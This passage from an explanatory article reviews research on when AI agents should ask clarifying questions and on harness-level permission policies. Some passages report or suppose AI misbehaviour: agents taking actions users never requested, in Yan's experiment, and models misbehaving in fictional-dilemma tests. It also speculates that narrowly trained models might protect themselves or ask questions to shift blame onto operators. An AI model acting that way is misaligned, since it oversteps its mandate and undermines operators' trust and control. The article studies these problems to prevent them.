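| Completion, questions and wrong guesses | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.7 |

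If the user answers questions, the second reward still favours guessing, but the third favours asking until the model is more than 90% sure. That threshold follows from the same reasoning as Horvitz's for LookOut, and it should vary with the harm a wrong guess would do. If a wrong guess did no harm beyond losing the point, the model should guess once it was more than 70% sure.

A model trained with simulated users who reply instantly also learns that waiting for a reply does no harm. Training on timing, like testing it, therefore needs varied reply times and a penalty for harmful delay.

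### Two training methods from 2025

Developers often train chat models on people's preferences between two replies. If the people judging don't see what happens next, they may prefer a confident answer to a clarifying question. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2025) judged each reply by the conversation that followed. They simulated users who meant different things by the same question, let each one respond, and checked whether the model's final answer suited that user. The gains over standard training were modest. F1, which here measures how well the answers covered the different meanings, rose by 5%. In a version where the model also had to decide whether to ask, its decisions were 3% more accurate.

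*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to writing documents, programming and mathematics:

1. The model replies to a simulated user.
2. The program plays out several possible continuations of the conversation.
3. It scores each one for the quality of the result and how well the model worked with the user, and deducts points for length.
4. The average score becomes the reward for the original reply.

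Task performance averaged 18.5% higher than that of the comparison models. In a study with 201 people, satisfaction rose by 17.6% and the time they spent fell by 10.4%. Asking questions can therefore save people time overall, even though each question takes some.

The researchers also tested the trained model on questions about short texts, a task it hadn't trained on. It asked for clarification on about half of the ambiguous questions, up from about a sixth before training. But it also answered only about 70% of the clear questions directly, down from about 90%, so its tendency to ask had carried over better than its ability to tell when to ask.

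These experiments used conversations, where a wrong answer does no immediate damage and waiting for the user to think doesn't prolong a problem such as a server failure. Deng and colleagues' small question-asking model is closer to an agent's work, but their reward didn't penalize delay either.

### Does the training carry over to new situations?

No developer can write an example for every instruction that omits a time. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., Anthropic, May 2026) examined the related question of whether training older Claude models in good conduct carries over to very different situations. Training a model on cases resembling a test improved its score on that test but not its behaviour in separate audits. Training it to advise people on ethical dilemmas worked better, and cut its own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Documents about the constitution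 and stories about AIs behaving well also helped.

The study concerned ethical conduct, so it supports only a cautious inference about unclear instructions. A model trained on thousands of questions like "Which file?" may learn to ask about files. It has a better chance of asking "Now or tonight?" if it also learns that an agent should ask because the operator may want something else and some mistakes are permanent. Researchers could test this by training two models on instructions that leave the object unclear, one with explanations and one without, and comparing them on instructions that leave the timing unclear.

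Narrow rules may also have unwanted effects. Anthropic gives the example of training Claude to always recommend professional help when someone discusses emotions, even when that isn't in the person's interest. Claude might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person. Training an agent to confirm every deletion could have a similar effect, and the agent might then ask questions mainly to shift the blame to the operator.

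### Changes outside the model

Operators who can't retrain a model can still change its harness. The simplest addition is a tool for asking the user a question. Codex-5.1-mini asked more in its maker's own harness, possibly because it had an obvious way to ask. But Gemini 3 Flash had such a tool in Gulati and colleagues' office tasks and never used it.

Operators can also set defaults, perhaps in a glossary of defined terms. OpenAI uses defaults in the Model Spec because working out every answer from general principles would make its models less predictable. The Model Spec distinguishes defaults that context can override from those that only an explicit instruction can override. Operators could likewise let context override the glossary's default of restarting after 18:00, but keep "never restart the payment server during a sale" in force until someone with authority lifts it.

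A third option is a permission policy, a set of standing rules that the harness applies to the agent's actions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared such policies with two alternatives in an experiment with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each participant supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

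One group approved or rejected every action. For the second group, a model reviewed each action automatically. The third group wrote a policy by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information.

The policies blocked the least of the agent's overreach, 20.1 percentage points less than approving every action and 14.5 points less than automatic review. The 95% confidence intervals are wide (8.1 to 32.1 points and 3.2 to 25.8 points), but neither includes zero. The policies reduced the number of prompts from 18 to an average of 10.9, but they didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent setting up the rules.

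Most participants had postponed the decision by choosing "ask", which they did for 114 of the 140 rules, so they were prompted about most of the overreach. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead under the policies, people had approved 133, and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. The three designs differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show why people with policies approved more. Participants were also supervising a simulated day, and might have been stricter with their own money and files.

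Choosing "ask" is understandable when a rule covers every deletion, from an old newsletter to a family's photographs. Narrower rules might be easier to commit to, and they could include timing and manner, which the four categories left out. For example, an operator could write, "Restart the mail server without asking between 18:00 and 06:00. At other times, ask first unless it has stopped responding." The harness could check the time and the server's state, so the agent would need to ask only before restarting a working server during the day.

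The harness could also suggest rules based on the operator's answers. If an operator has answered "tonight" to three questions about restarts, the harness could offer to make that the rule. Yan describes an earlier system, Janus, that turns single decisions into broader rules, and tests with simulated users showed that a rule suited to one case may not fit a later one. The suggested rule should therefore name the server and the hours, so that the agent doesn't apply three answers about the mail server to the payment system.
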